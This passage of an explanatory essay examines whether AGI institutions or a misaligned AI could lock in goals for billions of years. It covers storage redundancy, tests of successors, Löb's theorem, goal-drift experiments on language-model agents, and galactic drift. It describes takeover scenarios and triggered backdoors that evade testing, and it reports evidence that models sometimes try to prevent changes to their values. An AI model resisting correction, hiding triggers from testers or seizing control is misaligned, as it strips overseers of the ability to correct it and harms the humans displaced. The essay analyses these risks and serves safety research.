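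| 3 | 3 in a million | Practically certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | More than 99.99% |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 3% |
| 9 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | About 1 in 8,000 |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | About 1 in 2 million |

Each extra pair of copies divides the yearly risk by roughly 300, which is why this kind of protection is so cheap.

In the EA Forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data (about eight quadrillion bits) intact for a billion years. A co-author answered with a similar calculation that used a more realistic error rate, taken from ordinary computer memory, and assumed daily repairs. With one copy, any given bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving unchanged. With three copies, the petabyte would still contain about a million errors. With five, it has about a 99.99% chance of surviving without any errors. Keeping five copies at each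 of five sites, in case of earthquakes and careless deletions, brings the total to 25 petabytes.

This assumes a working civilization that can supply electricity and replace old hardware. Giving this protection to every bit the civilization ever used would be a heavy burden, but it might need to protect only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. Computations can be protected similarly if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer.

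### Errors that every copy shares

These results depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose a single event, such as a faulty software update, also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting all eleven copies in the same way. The yearly risk is then more than two billion times higher than before, and the goal lasts about a million years on average. Keeping a thousand copies wouldn't help, because the update would reach them all. To keep the risk over a billion years below 1%, the AI would have to keep the yearly chance of any such event below about one in 100 billion.

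Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that small hardware faults occur independently. This assumption fails for larger accidents, since a meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once. They propose storing copies far apart, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Large accidents are also easy to notice, so an institution could replace a lost copy quickly.

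Copies that think alike can all make the same mistake, however far apart they are. A reader in the same EA Forum discussion imagined a civilization that had locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. In this scenario, one of its AIs finds a convincing argument for a more efficient way to produce pleasure, but the argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all its AIs share, and the new design produces something else. Every copy votes for the design, and the civilization stops pursuing its goal, even though the stored goal is unchanged. The author who replied broadly agreed that this is an open problem for civilizations that want to keep thinking about their values.

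### Consulting preserved minds

A stored goal also has to be usable in situations that nobody foresaw, and writing is poorly suited to this. Finnveden and colleagues observe that we can't tell what the Bible's authors would have thought about moral dilemmas that new technologies create, because they didn't record their views in enough detail. An AI with a goal as simple as making paperclips could have similar trouble. It might have to decide whether a clip too small to hold paper counts, or whether a simulated one does.

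Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead of descriptions. These could be uploaded human minds, or AIs that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant and how they would judge difficult cases. If a new question arose thousands of years later, the institution would start up an original copy, explain the situation and ask what to do. The copy could not have drifted while it was stored.

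The explanation could influence the answer, since a mind may reach a different conclusion if it hears the arguments in a different order. The institution could therefore start many copies of the mind, brief them differently and let them discuss the case. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others. This would make the outcome less arbitrary, though still somewhat arbitrary.

How much an AI would have to do to keep its goals depends on how its mind works. If its goal were a separate component that learning never altered, it could mostly rely on protecting that component. Human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so experience can change them. If an AI's values were spread out in the same way, ordinary work could gradually change them, and the AI would have more need for a copy of its original self to compare itself with.

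The preserved minds might disagree no matter how they were briefed, or a new idea might seem to corrupt every mind that considered it. A cautious institution could then choose an option that was safe but not ideal, and train simple AIs to recognize the idea and keep it away from everyone else. It could go further and ban philosophy, or halt all technological change so that few new situations arose. Even incoherent values might last a very long time if the institution allowed nobody to examine them.

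But a civilization that stopped developing technology too early might never leave Earth, where rising heat from the Sun will probably kill all complex life in one to two billion years.

### Checking successors against the originals

An institution that wanted better AI would have to make sure the new systems shared its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose putting each new system through many simulated situations, including emergencies in which it could seize power. If the testers are at least as capable as the system, they should notice any clue that it is being tested, and they can remove that clue.

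Stronger AI systems are harder to check, so one proposal is to improve AI in small steps and have many copies of the older system spend a long time examining each decision the new one makes. If the testers' goals began to drift because of what they were reading, even a few unaffected copies could raise the alarm and reset all the copies to an earlier state.

Some tests are impossible to set up. Multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but finding them from their product can take far more computing power than anyone has. A disloyal successor could behave perfectly until someone showed it the two factors of a particular huge number. The testers couldn't produce those factors, so they would never see the disloyal behavior. Finnveden and colleagues suggest watching a system closely whenever it receives such an input, and inspecting its internal computations for hidden intentions. They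 are significantly uncertain about how readable future AI will be, but think that an institution willing to make the necessary sacrifices could more likely than not develop AI it could inspect.

For routine work, the institution could frequently reset each system to a tested state. A system that needed a long memory, such as one doing research, would have supervisors who approved its results without taking in everything it had read.

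### Death, rebellion, technology and outsiders

Past regimes have changed for reasons that might not apply to machines, most obviously because their rulers died. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Software doesn't age, and backups protect it from accidents and assassins. But death may matter less than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that if dictators didn't age, they would stay in power only four years longer on average.

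Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or officials join them or decline to stop them. A regime whose army, police and administration consisted of loyal AIs would not face that problem. Rebels without inside help would have to defeat a far stronger opponent that could watch them constantly. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and they expect the price to fall. A rich institution could eventually afford a separate AI to watch each person.

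New technology can change which values succeed. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These shifts should stop once a civilization has invented everything important. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that, even before then, any invention would let a weak faction defeat a dominant one that could produce as many loyal agents as it wanted.

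Outsiders ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. A regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies on Earth, but it would have to stop people from escaping into space and building a rival civilization there. Karnofsky regards competition between societies as the source of change most likely to survive advanced technology. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a single power rules everything. How long a civilization spanning many stars could remain a single power is a separate question.

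Natural disasters seem less threatening. Ord puts the risk that one destroys humanity's prospects at about 1 in 10,000 this century, and machines would be harder to kill than people. The main global danger from an asteroid or a supervolcano is dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops. An AI civilization could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

That leaves aliens, who might be stronger than the civilization when the two first meet. According to the models that Finnveden and colleagues consider best, any such meeting is probably billions of years away.

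### How strong the claim is

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it will happen. They think AGI-based institutions could, with high probability, competently pursue any of a wide variety of values for at least millions and plausibly trillions of years. This estimate assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself.

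The parts of the argument about storing information and preventing disruption seem solid to them. They are less certain that AI systems can be kept loyal, because they can't show that they have identified every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating. Setting aliens aside, they think a stable society lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, and that the arguments fairly robustly support giving this at least a 20% chance.

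They also give a reason why lock-in could become likely. Suppose a changing society has a one-in-10,000 chance each century of entering a stable state that it never leaves. After a million years, the chance that it has done so is about 63%. Karnofsky makes the same point, that a society open to change has endless chances to close itself off and may never reopen once it does. In Markov chain terms, a system that can always reach an absorbing state will eventually end up in one. This holds only if the state is absorbing and the chance of entering it doesn't shrink towards zero.

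A society also wouldn't have to become perfectly stable all at once. It could secure itself for a few decades, use that time to secure itself for a few centuries, and so on.

### Putting a misaligned AI in the institution's place

*AGI and Lock-in* explicitly leaves aside what would happen after an AI takeover. *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel 2021) is more relevant to that case because it claims that a stable, goal-directed AGI could permanently fix its own goals. But this assumes that the AGI is already stable and goal-directed, which would be in doubt for a real misaligned AI.

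A misaligned AI that had taken over would have some advantages over a human institution in keeping its goals. In future A nobody is left to oppose it, and in future C people are alive but unable to oppose it. It wouldn't need agreement from the world's governments or a compromise between founders who wanted different things. A human institution might also value the consent of its citizens, who could one day demand a new system. Finnveden and colleagues note that the institution might then have to give up either its power or its respect for its citizens' wishes, a choice a paperclip AI would never face.

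A superintelligence would have a stronger motive than humans have to keep its goals. Many people are unsure what the distant future should be like, or want later generations to decide, but Bostrom argues that most agents with a definite long-term goal would prefer to keep it. Nearly all the matter an AI could use lies beyond the solar system, so an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would lose almost all the paperclips it could have made if its goal changed before it got there. Using a few planets' worth of resources to prevent this could easily be worthwhile.

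The greatest difficulty is that the AI would have to work out how to give an AI the intended goals, which its makers had failed to do. Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI systems can be aligned with a chosen goal, but a misaligned AI might come to power when nobody knew how to do this. If it built a more intelligent successor, that successor could betray it much as it had betrayed humanity.

A superintelligence could avoid the problem of aligning its successors for a while by copying itself exactly and not building anything smarter. With no competitors, it would have little need to hurry. It could spend ten thousand years learning to align successors, using methods too slow or expensive for a company racing its rivals. An AI with rivals would have less freedom to wait, because one of them might overtake it.

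A superintelligence would also have to find out what its goal was. An AI that got its goals from training might have a mix of tendencies that had never come into conflict, and no explicit instruction such as "make paperclips". An exact copy would preserve all of these tendencies, including any tendency to change with experience. If the AI tried to write its goal down more clearly, as Omohundro expects, it would have to decide which tendencies were part of the goal and which were accidents. If it made a small mistake, it could then protect that mistake for a billion years as carefully as the goal itself.

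Shared errors might be a bigger problem for the AI than for a human institution. An institution could ask uploads of many different people, as well as several kinds of AI, to check one another's reasoning. If a lone AI trusted only its own copies, thousands of them could vote on a question and all have the same blind spots. It could create differently designed minds to check its work, but it would first have to be confident that they shared its goal.

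## Where the argument for goal preservation may fail

The argument that an intelligent agent will protect its goals assumes that the agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has now, and that it can tell which changes would leave those goals intact. Some philosophers deny that rationality requires the first. The second is open to doubt because of a theorem of logic, the difficulty of aligning successors, and the possibility that an AI's goals aren't a separate part of its mind.

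### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent can abandon a goal without making any mistake. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom want a conclusion about almost any superintelligence, however strange its goals, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

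1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. Before an agent drops a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it.
3. After the agent drops the goal, nobody may achieve it, but it is no longer the agent's goal.
4. So at no time does the agent fail to achieve a goal that it has at that time.
5. Means-rationality therefore doesn't forbid dropping a goal.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up this goal on Monday night, so when she turns down a friend's cake on Tuesday, eating cake is no longer her goal.

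A critic in the same discussion replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it. The critic argues that she is irrational because she failed to take a necessary step while she still wanted the wall painted, not because the wall stays unpainted. Failing to press the button seems no different from failing to buy paint that day when the shop is about to close for the week, which would also be irrational.

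Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection and treat the goal as a special kind of means. They think an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal as long as it will no longer have the goal when it fails. This fits some human goals well. Someone who wants to finish a jigsaw only as long as she enjoys it loses nothing by giving up once she stops enjoying it. But Marian wants the wall to be blue whatever she comes to want later, and the objection seems right for goals like hers.

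The disagreement therefore depends partly on what it means to have a goal. Suppose an AI makes ten items a year for ten years and scores one point for each item that serves its goal. After the first year, it can keep its goal of making paperclips, switch to making staples, or adopt a trivially easy goal that earns it 1,000 points a year. The table gives its total score under three ways of judging these options.

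| How the AI judges its options | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to staples | Switch to the easy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, over ten years | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| By whatever goal it has at the time, over ten years | 100 | 100 | 9,010 |
| By its present goal, over the first year only | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only the AI in the first row has a reason to protect its goal. The second would rush to adopt the easy goal, and the third is too short-sighted to care. Several commenters suspected Southan and colleagues of describing the second or third AI. Southan denied this, and said that the paper claims only that an AI that dropped its goal would not be instrumentally irrational, and doesn't predict what any AI will do.

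Southan also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other reasons to expect an AI to keep its goals. One commenter thinks developers will probably build AIs that care about their goals the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, because humans are like this and current AIs seem to be too. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that it assumes a superintelligence won't be completely alien.

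Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory to argue that even agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards preserving them. Though weaker than a requirement, this bias makes goal preservation a reasonable default expectation. Even if the timing problem is sound, an AI that judges everything by its present goal would still protect that goal, and people might well build one.

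### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

An agent that wants to keep its goal must also trust the systems it builds. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical difficulty with such trust, which they called the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents*, an introduction to the topic, describes an agent as "tiling itself" when it creates a similar agent, which creates another, and so on. The question is how the first agent can know that all the later ones will keep similar goals.

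Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal system *T*, that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, but it knows that *T* will contain a proof that each of the successor's actions serves the goal. To conclude that the actions really will serve the goal, it needs the general principle that whatever *T* proves is true.

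*T* can't establish this principle about itself if it is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*", then *T* also proves *P*. If *T* could prove that first statement for every *P*, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The idea of the proof is this:

1. Assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*".
2. Construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent, in *T*, to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Logicians have a standard method for building such self-referring sentences.
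3. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* can also prove that it has proved *L*, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *P* in *T*.
4. By the assumption in step 1, *P* follows. So if *T* proves *L*, then *P*.
5. *T* can carry out steps 3 and 4 itself, and their conclusion is equivalent to *L*. So *T* does prove *L*, and by step 3 it proves *P*.

The agent could avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker proof system, since a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor would then need a still weaker system for its own successor. If the first agent started at level five, and each level could be used to prove only lower levels reliable, the lineage would run out of levels after five generations. Starting higher would only postpone this, and each generation would still have to reason with a weaker system than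 its parent's, even though successors are meant to be more intelligent.

In the comments on Soares's (2013) *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, a reader suggests requiring every successor to prove in *T* that its actions are safe and to impose the same rule on its own successors. The reader recognizes that this would stop the lineage from ever improving its basic logic. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about continuing this research, similarly suggests accepting a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and letting everything it trains become more powerful.

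Another approach relies on approximate trust instead of proof. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, derives a case in which an agent's error about its own future choices carries through to the final result without growing. This doesn't guarantee tiling, because the error is a permanent obstacle unless it also shrinks towards zero as the agent learns.

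A practical agent probably doesn't need proof that its successor is reliable. The obstacle to such a proof applies equally to an improved successor, an exact copy, and the agent's own future self. An agent that always demanded such a proof couldn't rely on itself to finish a two-day job, so any AI capable of taking over the world must have found some other basis for trust, such as testing and past experience.

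If an AI rewrites itself without proof that its goal will be preserved, small risks add up over very long periods. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of altering the goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites. To raise that to 99.9%, the AI would have to reduce the risk to one in a billion per rewrite, and it's hard to see how tests alone could establish such a low risk.

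Tests can also measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own code, and found that a version's score on programming benchmarks can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Other researchers had built on the highest-scoring versions, assuming these would lead to the best later ones. The study was about coding ability, not goals, but an AI that judged successors by their behaviour could make a similar mistake by approving one that passes every test but later builds something disloyal.

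### A misaligned AI's own alignment problem

The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts the usual argument that an AI will make itself more intelligent because intelligence helps with almost any goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that the AI's incentives are more complicated. If the AI can't align a more capable successor, that successor could threaten it much as it threatens us.

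Salib thinks an AI would be no safer editing itself than building something new. If its values shifted partway through an upgrade, the altered AI would want to keep its new values, so it wouldn't restore the old version. The original AI might try to stop just before the shift, but Salib doubts it could predict the shift unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of working out what a trained network's internal numbers do.

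An AI that refused to improve for this reason would keep its goals, so the objection is weaker against goal preservation than against the idea that an AI could keep the same goals while becoming vastly more intelligent. A paperclip AI that only ever made exact copies of itself could still produce future A.

Whether an AI would copy itself or build an improved successor depends on how much it could gain from the successor. Suppose the AI could settle 1% of the stars that the successor could, and a successor with different goals would be worth nothing to it. It should then build the successor if there is more than a 1% chance that the successor would share its goals. If the AI could settle 90% of those stars itself, the chance would need to be above 90%. So an AI that was weak or under threat would have much more reason to risk its goals than one that already ruled the Earth.

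Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of objection in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another part of their book's online supplement. They expect that AIs will eventually be able to change themselves freely. An AI might learn to understand and edit its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or it might design a different kind of AI that is easier to understand.

Being able to inspect and copy itself gives an AI no advantage over its developers, who have all its weights and can run as many experiments on copies as they like. Its advantages would be greater intelligence and, if it had no rivals, more time. It could also begin with upgrades that hardly affect its goals, such as faster hardware. Checking a successor would be easier for an AI with a simple goal than for one with complicated values.

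These advantages make Salib's objection much less persuasive for a patient superintelligence that had already taken control. The objection is stronger for the first AIs that could improve themselves, because they might understand their own minds no better than their developers do. But those AIs might not get to choose, because a company that wants a more capable model can train one without the current model's permission.

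### Goals mixed up with everything else

Some of these difficulties would disappear if an AI had a separate "values file" that learning never changed, but in *AGI and Lock-in* Finnveden was mostly thinking of AIs without one.

Suppose an AI's honesty consists of thousands of small habits that it picked up from examples. It then learns about novels, poker and negotiation, and learns from each that some false statements are harmless. Every lesson may be correct. But the habits it uses to recognize harmless falsehoods are also the habits that made it honest, and after enough lessons it might deceive people in situations where it once would have refused. It would never have decided to change its goals, so a policy of rejecting such changes wouldn't have helped.

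The best reply is that values can be robust even when they are mixed up with knowledge. People can study physics for years and still love their children. An AI could also periodically compare itself with a stored copy, or rebuild itself to separate its values from its knowledge. The comparison would reveal changes, but the AI would still have to decide whether they were corruptions or just better knowledge. To rebuild itself, it would have to state exactly what it valued, and it could make errors in doing so.

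Even a perfectly preserved values file might stop making sense. A goal consists of a formula and a way of connecting the formula to the world, and error correction protects only the formula. Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible to exist at the same moment, and initially assumes that time is the same everywhere. It then learns from relativity that whether two distant events happen at the same moment depends on how the observer is moving. If a ship passed a factory at a tenth of the speed of light, the ship's "now" on the other side of a galaxy 100,000 light years wide would differ from the factory's by about 10,000 years.

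The AI would have to replace its goal with one that fits the new physics. It could count the paperclips in the reference frame of the galaxy's centre, or add up how long each paperclip lasts. Its old goal doesn't determine which to choose, because it was defined as if there were only one way to count.

This seems to matter little in future A, since either choice leads to a galaxy of paperclips. It may matter more in future B, where the machines have richer values. If they wanted their friends to live long and happy lives, and then discovered that minds could merge, split and share memories, they might have to decide what counted as a friend or a life. Different reasonable answers could lead to very different civilizations.

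### Goal drift in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure whether existing AI agents keep to their goals. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a portfolio for an imaginary firm. Each model's system prompt, the instructions that come before everything else, gave it the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch.

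The main score compares an agent's purchases under pressure with its purchases without pressure. An agent that spends 80% of its budget on suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 random settings on four models.

The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximize profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain instruction to minimize emissions. A more emphatic instruction, which told the agent to follow its "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift in both cases. Messages worked best when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example with the argument that higher profits would help pension funds.

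In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily as a means of reducing emissions, then switch back. Arike and colleagues used it to look for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of chasing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs. Even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text), its only lapse was a slight failure to sell shares it already held. But the same model scored above 0.9 when it was under pressure to abandon a plainly stated profit goal.

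Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long, meaningless message, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions didn't seem to be the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents tend to imitate whatever they appear to have been doing. Most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

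Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift. But when other models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps on the temporary goal and then failed to switch back properly before the other models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten steps.

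The result depends a lot on the setting. Menon and colleagues also asked models to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a simulated emergency room, under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models might also favor one goal over another.

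In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt partway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on with the old goal. They may have been preserving it, or they may not have noticed the change. It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is defending its goal or repeating itself.

All these goals came from instructions, which differ from whatever values a model acquires in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) finds that coding agents drift more readily in some directions than others, depending partly on how well the instructions agree with the model's values. An agent that abandons an instruction it dislikes may be acting on values that haven't changed. Arike and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values, even when no prompt tells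 them to.

### Traits that pass between models

If older systems produce training data for newer ones, values can also spread without anyone intending it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, beginning an answer with "Purrfect!" or naming the cat as its favourite animal.

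Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers later found it in a Gemma model. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, the effect may be weak evidence about systems that learn in other ways.

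In a machine civilization, such an effect could help goals survive from one generation to the next, even when nobody had written them down properly. It could also pass on a flaw that no inspection of the training data would reveal.

We can learn very little about a superintelligence from these experiments. The trading agents could not edit their own weights or choose their successors, and the longest runs were only somewhat over 100,000 tokens. Their lapses also look more like habit or confusion than a deliberate change of goals, and a more capable AI might notice and correct them, as GPT-5.1 usually did. Taking over the world also probably requires pursuing a plan for a long time against opposition, so an AI that succeeded would probably be much less prone to such drift than a typical model.

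## Whether a machine civilization would split and drift

A machine civilization could change even if every AI in it can keep its own goal for as long as it wants. Its members might have had different goals from the start, and those with one goal might come to outnumber those with another, just as the average height of a population can change even though no adult grows.

### One founder or several

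If a single AI seizes power and fills the galaxy with copies of itself, the civilization begins with one goal. If several AIs built by rival companies or countries take over together, it begins with several, even if the AIs cooperate at first.

Rival AIs might merge, a possibility Guive Assadi discusses in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Some futurists expect advanced AIs to coordinate easily, because they could show each other their code and modify themselves so that they had to keep their promises. An AI whose goal was paperclips and an AI whose goal was staples could then build a joint successor with both goals.

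Assadi doubts this would be so easy. If the AIs resemble today's neural networks, their "code" may be as hard for them to read as our brains are for us. Even readable code can hide harmful behavior. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that looks harmless to experts but does something else. The 2015 task was to write a program to verify nuclear warheads under a disarmament treaty, and the winning entry could be made to accept objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads.

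A fair deal can also be unstable. Suppose two AIs agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they divide the stars 60 to 40 without fighting. The first AI now has more resources and can demand a new division. If the second expects this and can't prevent it, it may prefer to fight before the deal makes its rival stronger.

### What distance does to copies

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide, so sending a message across it and getting a reply takes about 200,000 years. Suppose a settlement 50,000 light years from the capital abandons the common goal. News reaches the capital 50,000 years later, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light takes another 100,000 years to arrive. By then, rebels expanding at the same speed could have settled everything within 75,000 light years. Loyal neighbours could respond much sooner, so a civilization that wanted to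 stay united would need reliable defenders everywhere.

Moving a copy of a program to another star doesn't change its goals, and each settlement can store its own backups. A civilization spread across a galaxy does need somewhat more copies per settlement than one on a single planet. With eleven copies and the failure rates assumed earlier, a settlement has a 4.6 in 10 million chance of losing its goal within a billion years. Among 100 billion settlements, about 46,000 would lose it. With seventeen copies per settlement, the chance that even one settlement would lose its goal falls to about 0.2%, provided that the copies fail independently.

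Distance makes it harder for branches of a machine civilization to agree on new questions, such as what a paperclip AI should count as "the same moment" after it learns relativity. Two branches 80,000 light years apart might choose different answers, and both could sincerely claim to have kept the original goal. Each would have acted on its answer for 80,000 years before it heard about the other's.

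Identical copies could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance, for example, to use a tie-breaking rule or to consult the same preserved mind and brief it the same way. Assadi points out that people who share a goal can't have a collective action problem in the strict sense, because nobody gains by acting against the group. They can still have trouble sharing information.

Identical copies of an AI share a goal only if the goal refers to the same thing for every copy. Copies of an AI that wants paperclips to exist all have the same goal, but copies of an AI that wants to control as many stars as possible have conflicting goals, because each wants the stars for itself. A civilization descended from the second kind of AI could have a civil war even if every participant ran identical code.

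### Cosmic isolation

Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 other galaxies together in what astronomers call the Local Group. Beyond it, space is expanding at an accelerating rate. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that in about 150 billion years not even light will be able to cross from the Local Group to the nearest neighbouring group. He mentions other estimates of 100 billion and 175 billion years. (Assadi cites Ord's paper but gives "tens of billions of years". That is too soon for light, though a spacecraft limited to 2% of light speed would lose access after about 80 billion.)

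Ord calls the time before this separation the era of connection, when outposts would have to keep their goals in harmony while wars and ideologies could still spread between them. He calls the time after it the era of isolation, when each group of galaxies would be on its own for trillions of years or more. A civilization that stayed inside the Local Group would never face this separation.

The most distant colonies would lose contact with home much earlier, in some cases before they existed. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light can still travel as a budget. Measured by where galaxies are today, light that leaves now can eventually reach those up to about 16.6 billion light years away. Suppose a probe travels to a galaxy at distance *R*, at a fraction *v* of the speed of light. During the journey,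 light could have gone *R*/*v*, so the journey uses up that much of the budget. Each message between the colony and home then uses up another *R*. The greatest distance at which *n* messages are possible is therefore given by

*R*/*v* + *nR* = 16.6 billion light years.

The share of the civilization's final volume within this distance is 1/(1 + *vn*)³. The table gives this share for four expansion speeds.

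| Expansion speed, as a share of light speed | Colonies that can never send a message home | Colonies that can send a message and get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 70% | 13% |
| Almost 100% | 88% | 4% |

A civilization expanding fast from its home galaxy could send early instructions after its probes and, for most colonies, never learn whether anyone followed them. But colonies in nearby galaxies could stay in contact. Olson calculates that one in NGC 300, about 6 million light years away, could exchange roughly 2,770 successive messages with the Milky Way.

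How far the civilization spreads depends partly on its goal. An AI that cared only about its home planet might gather resources from elsewhere to protect it, but it would gain nothing from colonies that could never send anything back. A paperclip maximizer would keep expanding, because it values paperclips wherever they are. Olson adds that expansion would continue despite drift as long as the inhabitants of each settled galaxy had some reason of their own to settle the next one. An observer therefore couldn't infer from steady expansion that the civilization had kept its goals.

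### Selection at the frontier

Even if no AI changes its goals, competition can change which goals are common. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models this for a wave of space colonization. Probes, which he calls seeds, land at stars or other useful places, build colonies and launch more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the place, because property rights would be hard to enforce against travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies also have different or mutable preferences and enough independence to act on them.

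Suppose most colonies at the frontier spend half their resources on art. A colony that spends everything on seeds can launch more of them, or faster and tougher ones, and reach the next stars first. If its descendants have the same priorities, they pull further ahead. This continues until no colony can go faster and still replace itself. At that point, on average, only one of the many seeds launched from each star survives to found a new colony.

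Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fell behind would have inherited the frontier's preferences, so they would hurry after the wave instead of building something lasting. He acknowledges that his analysis leaves out important possibilities, including coordination between colonies and further drift among colonists left behind. Hanson (2008) makes coordination central, arguing that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

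Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that uncontrolled evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent systems while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. He thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a global policy that changed which traits gave an evolutionary advantage.

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a possible precedent. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Assadi imagines competition similarly shaping digital minds, making them ever better workers and removing whatever doesn't help them work.

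Three conditions could each prevent this:

- A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted.
- Strong coordination between independent powers could achieve the same thing without a single ruler.
- A strong defensive advantage could let a group live as it liked without losing its territory to more competitive neighbours.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a defensive advantage, it is at least as likely as the absence of all three. For example, if there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong coordination given that, and a 50% chance of no defensive advantage given both, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. Assadi offers no estimate, but argues that dismissing the possibility requires great confidence in at least one of the three conditions.

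An evolutionary future isn't bad by definition. "Value erosion", a term Assadi credits to Allan Dafoe, is the danger that competition permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Assadi thinks this could plausibly be an existential risk, because what spreads best is unlikely to overlap perfectly with what is good.

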